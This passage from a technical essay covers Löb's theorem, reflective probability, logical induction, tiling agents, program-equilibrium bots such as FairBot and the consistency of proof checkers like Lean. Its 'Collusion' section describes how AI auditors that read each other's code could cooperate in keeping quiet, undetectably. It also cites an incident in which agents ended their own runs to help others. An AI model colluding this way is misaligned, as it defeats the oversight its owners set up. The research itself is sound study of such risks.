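- Suppose that P(C) > 0.9. By reflection, P assigns 1 to "P(C) > 0.9". The "if" part of C is then certain, so C is as probable as φ, and P(C) = 0.1. This contradicts the supposition.
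- Suppose that P(C) < 0.9. By reflection, P assigns 1 to "P(C) < 0.9". The "if" part of C is then certainly false, so C is certainly true, and P(C) = 1. This is a contradiction too.

So P(C) is exactly 0.9. Reflection does not require P to assign 1 to "P(C) ≥ 0.9", because 0.9 is the endpoint of the interval. C is false only if "P(C) ≥ 0.9" is true and φ is false, so that combination has probability 0.1. If φ is independent of the value of P(C), then "P(C) ≥ 0.9" has probability 1/9, or about 0.11.

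Curry's argument would now combine C with "P(C) ≥ 0.9" to get φ. C has probability 0.9 and "P(C) ≥ 0.9" has probability about 0.11, which guarantees only that φ has probability at least 0.01. The actual probability of φ is still 0.1, and the fixed-point proof still works if we fix that number in advance. So we can no longer use the Curry sentence to prove arbitrary sentences.

However, P(C) is in fact 0.9, so the "if" part of C is true. If φ is false, then C is false even though P assigns it a probability of 0.9. This error seems minor compared with triviality, since it concerns only whether a number lies exactly on a boundary.

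Löb's theorem shows that Henkin's sentence, which asserts its own provability, is provable, but the reflection principle doesn't settle the probability of the analogous sentence. *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic* grew out of an attempt to analyse such sentences, for example "This sentence is probably true". Let H be equivalent to "P(H) ≥ 0.9". Reflection forces P(H) to be 1 if it is above 0.9 and 0 if it is below, so P(H) can be 0, 0.9 or 1. A claim that comes true if an agent is confident enough of it could therefore end up with probability 0 or 1.

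### What the reflective P cannot do

An agent that wants to trust a successor with the same P would like P to give the reflection principle itself a high probability, but P can't. Let G be equivalent to "P(G) < 0.5". As with C, reflection implies that P(G) = 0.5. Now suppose that P assigned probability 1 to its own coherence and to the reflection principle. We could then reason inside P that if P(G) < 0.5, then by reflection this has probability 1, so G does too, and P(G) is not below 0.5. P would therefore assign 1 to "P(G) is not below 0.5", which is "not G", so P(G) would be 0, contradicting P(G) = 0.5. P is thus much like a sound theory T, for which the soundness schema is true but not provable in T.

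*Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* extends the result by showing that a coherent P that satisfies the reflection principle must assign probability 0 to the combined claim that it is coherent and that the principle holds. The post came from an attempt to give this claim a small positive probability and strengthen the agent's self-trust by repeatedly conditioning on it. This fails because conditioning can't raise a probability of 0. Allowing a small error ε helps with each sentence separately, but a commenter recalled, without remembering the details, a proof by Christiano that P cannot be certain of the general statement if ε is small enough.

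The second problem is that the fixed-point theorem gives no method for calculating P. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, the post that announced the paper on LessWrong, warned that the result did not yet resolve the Löbian obstacle, since doing so would require a computable version and a worked example of a self-modifying agent. Sam Eisenstat and a co-author later made some progress in *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution*. "Limit-computable" means that a program can produce approximations that converge on the right probabilities, although it may never be possible to compute how close they are.

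*How to express self-referential probability* instead gives some such sentences only a range of probabilities. It also argues that principles about an agent's knowledge of its own probabilities are consistent if they are stated with a truth predicate.

### Logical induction

Garrabrant and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, replaced the single perfect P with a computable sequence P₁, P₂, P₃, … that improves as a program runs for longer. They describe the sequence as a market in which each sentence has a share that pays $1 if the sentence turns out to be true. The share's price on day n is the sentence's probability on that day. The prices form a *logical inductor* if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

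This condition has many consequences, including a computable substitute for the reflection principle. In the long run, if today's price of φ lies between a and b with a little room to spare, the sentence stating that it lies between them has a price close to $1. The market can also price liar sentences, such as "today's price of this sentence is below $0.90", with a new copy each day. If the price kept settling at $0.95, every copy would be false, and a trader could profit by selling shares that never pay out. If it kept settling at $0.85, every copy would be true, and a trader could profit by buying shares that always pay $1. The price therefore converges on $0.90. Each copy is still true or false depending on whether its exact price is below $0.90, but traders can't exploit this, because the allowed strategies must change continuously with prices and so can't switch abruptly from buying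 to selling at that point. The daily version of C behaves in the same way if the price of φ stays at $0.10.

The market's *self-trust* is closer to what A1 needed. Roughly, today's price for φ, conditional on its price being above p on some later day, is at least about p. Today's market can therefore rely on a later market without computing the later prices, as the Vingean principle requires. But the guarantee is only asymptotic, meaning that the errors shrink to zero over time, and the theorem doesn't provide a date by which they are small enough for a chemical plant. The algorithm is also far too slow to run.

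Researchers have found it hard to extend an agent's trust in its later beliefs to trust in its later actions. In *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)*, a LessWrong contributor who writes as Diffractor worked out conditions under which an agent that maximizes expected utility would tile in any environment. A logical inductor meets some of these conditions in the limit, but Diffractor warned that the proof might have serious problems. Diffractor also wrote a post called *Logical Inductor Tiling and Why it's Hard*.

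Demski and colleagues give several reasons for the difficulty. Some decision theories consult the agent's earliest beliefs, and a logical inductor's first prices can be almost anything. Also, on any day the market has priced only finitely many sentences, and a sentence listing all of that day's prices is longer than any sentence it has priced, so the agent can't assign a probability to being in its present state of belief. Eisenstat proposed a construction to address this. The agent also needs sensible beliefs about actions it won't take, and the void bets from the five-and-ten problem make those hard to get. In 2023 Martín Soto and Demski added conditions that made one such decision theory definable, but it was not very good, and the work produced no tiling theorem.

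### "Understanding Trust"

In their March 2025 paper, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport at first set logical induction aside and ask what an ideal agent needs in order to tile. They use a definition of trust that does not mention proofs, in which one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other, given the opportunity. The definition is relative to a list of possible modifications, and the two agents can be the same agent at different times.

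This is weaker than a proof of Good(b), because an agent that wants the tank to burst can also trust its successor by this definition. A tiling theorem shows only that an agent will keep the properties it has, so someone still has to ensure that those properties are the right ones.

Their agents use updateless decision theory, which tells an agent to respond to an observation in the way it would have wanted to commit to beforehand. In the standard example, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. After heads, it asks the agent for $10. After tails, it pays the agent $100 if it predicts that the agent would have paid after heads. Before the toss, an agent that would pay can expect to gain $45 on average. An agent that reconsiders after seeing heads will refuse, so before the toss it would want to rewrite itself into one that pays. An updateless agent already pays, so it has no such reason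 to rewrite itself.

The first theorem is about UDT 1.1, a version that chooses its responses to all possible observations at once. It assumes *Policy Fairness*: the value of a set of responses depends only on the resulting behaviour. For every plan that involves self-modification, there is another that leads to the same behaviour without it. (A robot that would resolder its own circuits could instead make the same movements with the soldering iron, leave its circuits unchanged, and then act as the new circuits would have made it act.) By the assumption, both plans have the same value, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because the agent chooses all its responses in a single calculation, which leaves no later decision for it to trust.

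UDT 1.0 makes a separate decision for each observation, which is more realistic but can go wrong. Suppose an agent must press a red or green button twice, and forgets its first choice before making the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other choice to be red, it presses red. Such an agent might want to turn itself into a UDT 1.1 agent. The second theorem therefore adds an assumption called *Policy Coordination*, which says that if some plan is at least as good overall as the agent's own, then each response in that plan, judged separately, must look at least as good as the agent's own response. Removing all self-modification from the agent's plan leaves its value unchanged, so each unmodified response looks at least as good as the self-modifying one. This proves tiling, but Demski and colleagues admit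 that the agent trusts itself only because of a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that it believes its own decisions are good.

### Faith in Joint Argmax

Their third theorem is an attempt to derive the trust from the agent's knowledge of how it decides. It allows only modifications that change a single response and don't force further modifications. Suppose a controller is choosing a morning action, and one option is to rewrite its response to a night alarm so that it will open valve B.

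1. Rewriting is worth as much as not rewriting and opening valve B at night anyway. (This is a finer version of the fairness assumption.)
2. That is worth no more than the best combination of a morning action that rewrites nothing and any night action.
3. The best combination is worth no more than what the controller expects if it knows only that its night action will be the one from the best combination. (This is *Faith in Joint Argmax*; "argmax" means the option with the highest value.)
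4. The controller is certain that this night action is also the best one when judged by itself, and that it will choose whatever it judges best. So rewriting is worth no more than the best morning action that leaves the night response alone.

The controller doesn't have to predict what it will do at night, so the theorem satisfies the Vingean principle. But line 3 plays the same role here as the soundness schema did for A1. The controller needs it to get from "my night action will be the one that comes out best" to an expectation as high as the best action warrants.

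This can easily fail for a reasoner with limited time. Suppose the controller calculates that opening valve B at night is worth 7 and that nothing is worth more. It might still expect only 6 from "whatever I judge best tonight", because it hasn't worked out that this will be valve B. It would then rather commit to valve B in advance than leave the choice to its later judgment. Faith in Joint Argmax assumes that this doesn't happen. Demski and colleagues compare this assumption to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before knowing the move, and call it almost a violation of the Vingean principle.

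So the theorem proves that an agent has no reason to rewrite itself if it both understands its decision procedure and values the results of that procedure correctly in advance. The second condition is most of what we meant by trust. This is still some progress over the proof-based case, because assuming the whole soundness schema for one's own theory leads to a contradiction, and no similar argument is known against Faith in Joint Argmax. But the assumption contains expected values of statements about expected values, so the agent needs a P that can describe itself. Demski and colleagues suggest Christiano's framework for this and concede that it isn't computationally feasible.

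### Allowing for errors

*Tiling Without Omniscience*, a follow-up to their paper, lets Faith in Joint Argmax fail by ε. The proof uses this assumption only once and its other steps are exact, so the error does not grow, and the agent never prefers a self-modification by more than ε. In the valve example, ε is 1, so by its own estimate the controller can gain at most 1 from rewriting its response.

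The follow-up then argues that a learning agent can reduce the error. In each round the agent considers hypotheses that pair a recommended action with a promised reward, and it tests the promises against experience. Under further conditions on how well it tracks its rewards, the *average* error over all rounds tends to zero. An agent that errs badly in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on meets this standard, since it makes only 100 such errors in 10,000 rounds, but its large errors never stop. That is acceptable for an agent that places many small bets, but much less comforting when a single rewrite can remove a safeguard for good. Demski and colleagues had themselves noted that an agent can't learn the value of permanent changes to itself from experience, because it never sees all the consequences.

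The theorem also still assumes that, at least in the agent's picture of the world, its response to one observation carries no information about its response to another. The follow-up shows why with a small table. One choice of first action is worth 0.9 if the agent's second action is good and 0.2 if it is bad. The alternative is worth 0.8 or 0.1, so it is worse in both cases. But if the agent believes that the better choice goes together with the bad second action, and the alternative with the good one, it expects 0.2 from the better choice and 0.8 from the alternative. One can replace the theorem's assumption with a weaker condition that the agent can check for itself, but the agent may then miss the best possible plan. The other option is to require the agent to explore, which has the same drawbacks for a plant controller as epsilon-exploration.

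### After the Löbian approach

Demski said in a forum discussion that he lost interest in the Löbian approach to tiling because probabilistic results seem strong enough and their solutions look less suspicious. He would rather prove that a whole system's safety properties tile under reasonable assumptions than have an agent prove that each of its actions is safe. He would then check what happens when the assumptions are slightly wrong. This seems the right direction for systems that learn, but the theorems so far don't apply to any system that somebody could build, and Demski expects that much work remains.

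He still thinks that reasoning like Löb's may matter for cooperation between agents, where he hopes to replace the theorem with *Payor's lemma*. By this lemma, if T proves □(□x → x) → x, then T proves x. The proof starts from the fact that x implies □x → x. D1 and D2 then give □x → □(□x → x), which together with the hypothesis gives □x → x. By D1, T proves □(□x → x), so by the hypothesis it proves x. The proof uses neither a self-referential sentence nor D3, the condition that probabilities satisfy only with a margin. It therefore still works if we replace every □ with "has a probability of at least 0.9".

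## Does limiting the length of proofs remove the problem?

Any program on a real computer stops searching for proofs at some point. Suppose it considers only proofs of at most n characters, and write □ₙφ for "φ has a proof in T of at most n characters". For a fixed n, T proves "if □ₙφ, then φ" for every φ, and Löb's theorem no longer prevents this. If φ has a proof that short, T proves φ, and the conditional follows. If it has none, T can prove this by cases, one for each text of at most n characters, and the conditional follows because its "if" part is false.

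The difficulty is the length of that second proof. If it checks every text separately, it has to cover about 10¹⁷⁰ texts of 100 characters when there are 50 different characters. Cleverer proofs are shorter, but there is a limit to how short they can be. If φ is 0 = 1, the conditional means that no proof of at most n characters ends in a contradiction. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, cite a result of Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák that T needs at least n^ε characters to prove this, for some fixed ε above 0. As far as they know, it is an open question whether about n characters are enough. If they are not, an agent that wants to certify a successor's proofs in this way needs a larger limit than the successor has, so the limits shrink along the chain, just as the strength of the theories did.

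Löb's theorem also applies to length-limited proofs when a single short proof covers every limit at once. The standard example is a game between two programs.

### Two programs that read each other's code

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players either cooperates or defects. If both cooperate, each gets 2, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Defecting therefore gets a player 1 more whatever the other does, and a one-shot game has no later round in which the other could punish it.

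Suppose each player submits a program that reads the other's source code before choosing. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz studied a program that cooperates if and only if its opponent's code is identical to its own. Two copies cooperate, and neither player can gain by submitting a different program, which makes the pair a *program equilibrium*. But the cooperation is fragile, since adding a comment to one copy ends it.

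*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), which Barasz, Christiano and four others began at a MIRI workshop in April 2013, considers what the opponent does rather than how it is written. Its program FairBot cooperates if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot, and otherwise defects. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, although it seems that they should defect because each waits for a proof about the other. Let φ be the sentence "both FairBots cooperate".

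1. Suppose that PA proves φ.
2. Then PA also proves, for each program, that its opponent cooperates. Each program finds that proof and cooperates, so φ is true.
3. PA can verify lines 1 and 2 by reading the code, so PA ⊢ □φ → φ.
4. By Löb's theorem, PA ⊢ φ.
5. So the proof exists, both programs find it, and both cooperate.

Here φ is a self-fulfilling sentence, like the one that made the five-and-ten agent take the $5, but in this case the players want the result. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) assumes at the last step that the system is sound. This assumption is unnecessary, because the programs respond to the existence of a proof whether or not its conclusion is true.

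Soundness matters for a different claim, that nobody can exploit FairBot. FairBot cooperates with a defector only if its system proves a falsehood about what that opponent does, so one usually assumes that the system proves only true sentences about the outputs of the programs in the game. If the opponent always halts, consistency is enough, by the argument from the first section. A system that proved that a defector cooperates could also follow the defector's calculation and prove that it defects, which would make the system inconsistent. With a trivial system, which proves every sentence, FairBot would cooperate with everybody, including a program that always defects.

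This FairBot can't run on a computer, though. When there is no proof to find, it searches forever and never gets round to defecting.

### Critch's bounded theorem

*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016; published in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* in 2019) introduces FairBot_k, a version of FairBot that considers only proofs of at most k characters and defects if it finds no such proof that its opponent will cooperate. Critch reports that everyone he had seen try to predict what two copies would do against each other got it wrong at first, including himself and dozens of other mathematicians and computer scientists.

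Critch counts characters and not lines because a single line could be too long for any computer. His proof system S must be able to express every computable function, to write the number k in about log k characters (as binary notation does), and to abbreviate long expressions. He also needs a function E that bounds the cost of checking a proof inside S:

S ⊢ □_k φ → □_E(k) □_k φ.

This is a version of D3 that bounds the lengths of proofs. If φ has a proof of at most k characters, then S can prove, in at most E(k) characters, that φ has such a proof.

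The theorem concerns a formula p(k) about an arbitrary number k, and a computable function f that grows faster than E(c·log k) for every constant c. In its original form, it states that if

S ⊢ for every k, □_f(k) p(k) → p(k),

then there is a number k̂ such that

S ⊢ for every k > k̂, p(k).

In both lines, "for every k" comes after the ⊢, so a single proof has to cover all values of k. This is consistent with the observation about a fixed n, because there each conditional had its own proof, which could be enormous.

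To prove the theorem, Critch picks an intermediate limit g(k) that grows faster than log k but slowly enough that E(g(k)) stays far below f(k). He then constructs a Löb sentence with a parameter, ψ(k), which is equivalent to "if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p(k)".

1. Suppose that ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters.
2. S can prove this fact in at most E(g(k)) characters. Combining that proof with the proof of ψ(k) gives a proof of p(k). Its length is at most g(k) + E(g(k)) plus a multiple of log k.
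3. For large k, this total is below f(k), so the hypothesis gives p(k).
4. Without the supposition: for all large k, if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p(k). This is equivalent to ψ(k).
5. Lines 1 to 4 form a single proof, with a fixed number of characters, that covers all large k. To get ψ(k) for one particular k, we only have to add a few lines that contain that number, which takes about log k characters more. For large k the result fits within g(k), so ψ(k) does have a short proof, and line 4 gives p(k).

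Line 5 is why a large search budget brings back the self-fulfilling step. If k goes from 1,000 to 10¹⁰⁰, the programs can read proofs 10⁹⁷ times as long, but writing k down takes only 333 binary digits instead of 10. In Armstrong's attempt to prove Löb's theorem for probabilities, the margin in D3 stopped the argument at this point. Proof lengths also have a margin, but it is small compared with the room a large k provides.

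For FairBot_k, let p(k) be "two copies of FairBot_k cooperate" and let f(k) be k. If p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, both copies find it and cooperate. This follows from the code, and S can prove it for every k at once. So S also proves that the copies cooperate for every k above some k̂. The proof for each such k needs only a fixed number of characters plus about log k, so the programs find it when k is large enough.

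The two programs can have different code, and one can be in C++ and the other in Python. Critch proves that any two programs cooperate if their limits are large enough and S proves that each one cooperates whenever there is a short enough proof that its opponent cooperates. "Short enough" has to allow more characters when the opponent's code is longer.

### The repair of 2026

In July 2026 the mathematician Lionel Levine asked an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to check a list of open problems. According to Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, the model found a gap in the published proof of the bounded theorem and proposed a repair, and Critch then corrected the theorem's hypothesis. Levine calls the required condition *internal domination*, which most likely refers to line 3 above. Since lines 1 to 4 are supposed to be a proof in S, S has to *prove* that the total length is below f(k) for large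 k. It isn't enough for this to be true.

The original theorem requires f to grow fast enough but doesn't require S to prove that it does, and an example shows that this is too weak. Let p(k) be "no number below k codes a proof of a contradiction in S", and let f(k) be k if p(k) is true and 0 if it is false. If S is consistent, f(k) is always k, which grows fast enough. S also proves the theorem's other hypothesis, that if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k) is true. This holds trivially when p(k) is true, and it holds when p(k) is false because no proof has 0 characters. The original theorem would then imply that S proves that p(k) is true for every large k, and so proves its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out. Requiring S to prove that f grows excludes the example, because S can't prove it for this f.

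FairBot's f(k) = k does not cause this problem. But for a concrete proof system, someone still has to show that E, the overhead of checking proofs, is small enough, and that S can prove this. Levine lists this as a task, to be followed by finding an explicit value for k̂.

Duclaux and colleagues have since done the first part for one system, PA with two constants for the actions "cooperate" and "defect". Critch had only argued that E should grow about as fast as the length of the proof. Duclaux and colleagues prove a weaker bound, a polynomial of degree 16, which suffices because line 2 needs E only for very short proofs, whose length is at most some power of log k. They checked the whole argument in Lean 4, a widely used proof checker. AI agents wrote most of the formalisation's roughly 159,000 lines, 96,000 of which establish this bound. *Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, an earlier workshop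 paper by some of the same people, had given 45 theorems about which of nine programs cooperate with each other, and an automated pipeline could reprove 40 of them. Levine describes the bounded theorem in that version as one for a "bespoke proof calculus", so the move to ordinary proofs in PA is a real advance.

They show that k̂ exists but don't calculate it, and it could be very large. Suppose, generously, that the polynomial is the 16th power and that the proofs have only log₂ k characters. The checking effort then stays below k only once k exceeds 3 × 10³². The true threshold may be far lower, because the exponent 16 comes from the method of proof. Even so, nobody can run FairBot_k by trying all texts up to an interesting length. Duclaux and colleagues find out what their programs do by proving theorems about them, not by running them.

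Levine poses a more general question about the missing numbers as an open problem. If a proof of "if φ is provable, then φ" has k symbols, how many symbols can the shortest proof of φ need? He would like a polynomial bound with explicit constants for one standard system, which would turn the argument "from a possibility theorem into a budget". A modest first step would be to run the search for two small programs in a weak proof system and record the smallest k at which they cooperate.

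### Payor's lemma

Payor's lemma also leads to cooperation between two copies of a slightly modified FairBot. The lemma is that if □(□x → x) → x is provable, then so is x. The modified program cooperates if T proves "if it is provable that we both cooperate, then we both cooperate". If x is the sentence that two copies of this program both cooperate, then T proves □(□x → x) → x from their code, and so proves x by the lemma. T then also proves □x → x, and both programs find that proof and cooperate.

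Since the lemma needs no self-referential sentence, all that remains circular is the pair of programs: what each of them does depends on proofs about both. The Löb sentence is therefore a device for proving Löb's theorem and not the source of self-fulfilling proofs, and a designer can't avoid them by keeping self-referential sentences out of the specification. (The lemma does ask for more than Löb's theorem. Its proof first has to derive Löb's hypothesis, □x → x, from a stronger one.)

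The lemma also doesn't need D3, so it avoids the polynomial increase in proof length that D3 brings. Let each program search up to k characters for a proof of "if x has a proof of at most k/2 characters, then x". Turning a proof of x into a proof of that conditional adds only a multiple of log k characters, so for large k a proof of x within k/2 characters would make the programs cooperate. T can prove this from the programs' code. This is the same conditional the programs search for, so they cooperate once its proof fits within k characters. This should happen at a much smaller k than for FairBot.

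### When cooperation depends on a failed search

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, and so scores 2 when it could have scored 3 by defecting. PrudentBot, another program from the 2014 paper, cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it and that the opponent defects against DefectBot, which always defects. PrudentBot therefore defects against CooperateBot.

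To cooperate with FairBot, PrudentBot must prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. FairBot defects because it finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates. PA can't prove that no such proof exists without proving its own consistency, so PrudentBot makes this check in PA+1, the next theory up in the chain that the Löbian obstacle produced. When proof length is limited, PrudentBot makes the check with a larger limit instead.

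Proving that a proof search failed can take a longer proof than the search itself allows. For example, suppose a program searches all proofs of up to k characters for one showing that it defects, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. If the proof system S is sound, no such proof exists, because finding it would make the program cooperate and the proof's conclusion false. The search therefore fails, and the program defects. If S could always prove the consequences of a failed search within the same k characters, it could prove within k characters that the program defects, which contradicts the fact that no such proof exists.

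Duclaux and colleagues studied all 78 pairings of twelve programs, including each program with itself, and settled the outcomes of 69. The other nine depend on how many characters it takes to prove in S that S has no short contradiction, which is the open question from the start of this section. The outcome for two copies of a PrudentBot with limit k also depends on this number. They cooperate if the proofs they need fit within k, and defect otherwise.

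Self-fulfilling proofs can just as well lead to defection. CupodBot cooperates *unless* it proves that its opponent defects, which sounds friendlier than FairBot. But if there is a proof that two CupodBots defect, both find it and defect, so by the bounded theorem they do defect when k is large. (Against FairBot_k, a CupodBot with the same limit cooperates and FairBot defects, for every k. Swapping the two actions turns FairBot into CupodBot and every proof into another of the same length, so the two must act differently, and nobody can exploit FairBot.)

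Another program defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", which seems a sensible way to avoid being exploited. With a large enough search limit, it defects against every opponent, even CooperateBot. This happens because the conditional is true whenever the program defects, whatever the opponent does, so a proof that the program defects would also prove the conditional. Duclaux and colleagues use this result to refute an earlier published claim about the program. This is the same mistake as in the five-and-ten problem, and the search limit does not prevent it.

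### Simulation instead of proof

A program could also simulate its opponent and copy what it does. Two such programs would simulate each other forever, so each must sometimes act without simulating. Suppose each cooperates immediately with probability 5% and otherwise simulates the other and copies the result. When two copies meet, the nested simulations end after 20 levels on average, when one copy cooperates immediately. Every level above copies that, so both programs always cooperate. This method doesn't use Löb's theorem or rely on a proof system that could turn out to be inconsistent.

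However, a program that always defects can exploit this one 5% of the time. Lowering the figure to 1% helps, but the simulations then go 100 levels deep on average. According to Levine, people who favour simulation call it more robust and less mind-bending than the Löbian approach. It also seems more practical, since running a program 20 times is usually possible and searching all proofs of even 100 characters is not. But the proof-based program has the better guarantee for a system that must never cooperate with a defector.

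### Collusion

Two programs both score well when they cooperate, but other people may want them to defect. Suppose two AI systems audit each other's work in the chemical plant, and each gains by reporting the other's faults. If both would still rather that neither reported anything, they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma in which "cooperating" means keeping quiet. The plant's owners set up the audit because they expected both to defect. Levine warns that AI systems able to read each other's code could collude against the people they work for in ways that humans could neither match nor detect. Programs like FairBot could do this without exchanging any messages that someone could intercept.

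Duclaux and colleagues tested how much information programs need about each other to cooperate. They gave each of eight small programs only a list of the programs its opponent might be, with a probability for each. A program cooperated if the opponents it would cooperate with had a total probability of at least α. When α was 0.8 and the information was based on how the opponent behaves, mutual defection was the only equilibrium if the information removed 47% of the uncertainty about the opponent. At 48%, an equilibrium with full cooperation appeared, and every simulated population in which the more successful programs spread ended up there. For α = 0.5, the threshold was 14%. Programs that required certainty (α = 1) cooperated only when the information identified their opponent exactly.

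This suggests that limiting what AI systems can learn about one another would make collusion harder. I would not rely on the exact percentages, because they come from eight hand-picked programs and depend on how the unsettled pairings are filled in. Under the opposite assumption, full cooperation still appears when programs have a lot of information about each other, but without a single threshold. FairBot would also have to prove what a large neural network will do from its weights, and no one can yet prove much about that.

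In a blog post, *osgt is weird*, Critch wrote that results like his matter mainly because they show how counterintuitive such games are, and that we need more research before building many agents that can read and write code. Such agents now exist. Duclaux and colleagues mention the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face, in which some of OpenAI's agents ended their own runs to get information for others. They present this as a puzzle about why AI systems cooperate to their own disadvantage, but don't claim that the agents proved anything about each other.

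## Are the proof checkers behind today's safety proofs consistent?

Duclaux and colleagues used Lean 4 to check their theorems about programs that search for proofs. An engineer who wants a formal safety proof today would probably also choose Lean, or an older system such as Rocq (formerly Coq), Agda, or a checker for higher-order logic like HOL Light. Lean, Rocq and Agda are programming languages as well as logics. A proposition in these languages is a type, and a proof of it is a program that produces a value of that type. Curry's paradox can therefore take the form of a program, without any sentence that refers to itself.

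### The paradox as a program

Let P be any proposition, true or false. Suppose we can declare a data type Bad with a single constructor, mk, which packs a function from Bad to P into a value of type Bad.

Next we define a function f that takes a value b of type Bad, unpacks it to get a function g from Bad to P, and applies g to b. The result has type P, so f is itself a function from Bad to P, and mk can pack it into a value mk f of type Bad. Then f(mk f) has type P, so we have proved P.

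| The program | Curry's argument |
|---|---|
| the type Bad | a Curry sentence κ for P |
| unpacking b to get g | the step from κ to κ → P |
| applying g to b | modus ponens, which uses κ a second time |
| defining f | conditional proof of κ → P |
| packing f as mk f | the step from κ → P back to κ |
| f(mk f) | modus ponens again, which gives P |

The contraction step is in the definition of f, which uses b twice, once to get g and once as the input to g. A language that lets a function use each input only once would reject f.

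Running f(mk f) unpacks mk f to get f, then applies f to mk f, which is the expression we started with. The program therefore runs forever and never produces a value of type P. Haskell, an ordinary programming language, accepts the declaration of Bad, and its users know that a type guarantees a value only if the program finishes. A proof checker can't allow this kind of endless loop, because it would accept the program as a proof of P based on its type.

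### How Lean, Rocq and Agda exclude it

All three reject Bad because of a rule called *strict positivity*. A constructor may take values of the type it belongs to, or functions that return such values, but not functions that take them as input. A natural number can therefore contain a smaller number, and a tree can contain a function from numbers to trees. Bad breaks the rule because it appears to the left of the arrow in Bad → P. The rule also forbids a type from appearing to the left of two nested arrows, as T does in (T → P) → P. Thierry Coquand and Christine Paulin found that some types of this kind make a logic like Rocq's inconsistent, for a reason closer to Cantor's theorem than to Curry's argument.

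In *unsafe customizations*, a thread on Lean's public chat, Adjedj (2023) asked whether an option turns this check off. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that surely no option would allow a proof of False. Lean does allow types like Bad in definitions marked "unsafe", but Carneiro explains in *Lean4Lean* that, as far as ordinary definitions are concerned, the unsafe ones practically don't exist. Rocq and Agda have a switch that turns the check off, so anyone who receives a proof in either language should find out whether the author used it.

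A shorter way to prove P would be to define a program p of type P by the equation p = p. The checkers therefore accept a recursive definition only if they can verify that it terminates, usually because each recursive call works on a smaller piece of the input. This test alone would not reject f(mk f), since f never calls itself by name.

The third protection concerns the size of types. In 1971 Per Martin-Löf proposed a type theory with a type of all types, including itself. A year later Jean-Yves Girard showed that in such a theory every type has a value, so every statement is provable. His paradox adapts an older one about ordinals and doesn't need a type like Bad. With a type of all types, we can collect all the orderings in which no sequence descends forever and arrange them by length. This arrangement is itself such an ordering, so it belongs to the collection and comes before itself,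 which gives an endless descent.

The checkers use a hierarchy of levels, much as Tarski did for the liar paradox. Ordinary types belong to a type at level 1, which belongs to a type at level 2, and so on, so no type contains itself. Users seldom have to write the levels because the checkers infer most of them.

### A delay that keeps Löb's form

Delaying the use of Bad is a milder remedy than banning it. In *guarded recursion*, the type ▷A, read "later A", contains values of type A that become available one step from now. Two rules govern ▷. Anything available now is also available later, and a function available later can take an input available later and give a result later.

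Now let mk pack functions from ▷Bad to P instead of from Bad to P, and suppose we also have a function h from ▷P to P.

1. Take an x of type ▷Bad. One step from now we can unpack it and get a function g from ▷Bad to P.
2. By the first rule, x remains available one step from now, so we can apply g to it then. This gives a value of type ▷P.
3. Applying h gives a value of type P now.
4. Lines 1 to 3 define a function from ▷Bad to P. We can pack this function with mk, and applying the function to the packed copy gives P.

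Without h, the argument stops at line 2, where P is always one step away. With h, it proves (▷P → P) → P for every P, which nLab calls the Löb induction axiom. The derivation is Löb's proof with ▷ in place of □, and h corresponds to Löb's hypothesis "if φ is provable, then φ".

However, "later" differs from "provable" in that A → ▷A holds for every A, while A → □A does not. D1 lets us infer □A only when A has been proved in T without extra assumptions, but ▷A follows from A even when A depends on an assumption. That is why the axiom for ▷ can be a plain implication, whereas Löb's theorem requires a *proof* of □φ → φ.

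No contradiction follows, because ▷P → P isn't available for every P. We can think of sentences as holding or failing at stages 0, 1, 2 and so on. ▷P always holds at stage 0, and it holds at stage n + 1 if P holds at stage n. Löb induction is then ordinary induction on the stages. Iris, a Rocq framework for verifying concurrent programs, uses Löb induction constantly.

nLab also cites a result of Jason Gross, Jack Gallagher and Benja Fallenstein about *self-interpreters*. A self-interpreter takes the code of any program in its own language and returns the program's value. Read as a proof, it is a function from □P to P for every P, which is the soundness schema. In a language where every program halts and Löb's theorem holds, a self-interpreter would give every type a value, so no such program can exist.

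### What each checker has to assume

A checker like Lean has a large outer part that helps people write proofs and a small *kernel* that tests the finished proof. The outer part can guess, search, or call a language model, because the kernel tests whatever proof it produces. Whether the result is reliable then depends on whether the logic is consistent and whether the kernel correctly implements that logic. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$*, stress that neither condition implies the other.

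The logic T may itself be able to prove that the kernel implements T, which is an ordinary claim about a program. Gödel's second theorem doesn't rule out such a proof, because the claim that every proof accepted by the kernel obeys the rules of T doesn't imply that T is consistent. But a proof that T is consistent has to assume something that T cannot prove.

| Project | What it verified | What the consistency of the logic rests on | What remains open |
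|---|---|---|---|
| John Harrison's work on HOL Light (2006) | a detailed model of the kernel | an extra axiom that supplies a larger universe of sets | the rules for definitions; the code that actually runs |
| Candle (2022), a new version of HOL Light | the checker, down to machine code | a universe of sets large enough to interpret higher-order logic | the processor and operating system |
| MetaRocq | a type checker for a large part of Rocq's core language | an axiom that evaluating a well-typed program always ends | the termination check; some other features |
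| Lean4Lean | parts of a type checker for Lean 4 | for an earlier version of Lean's logic, ZFC with n inaccessible cardinals, for every n | data types; most of the checker's code |

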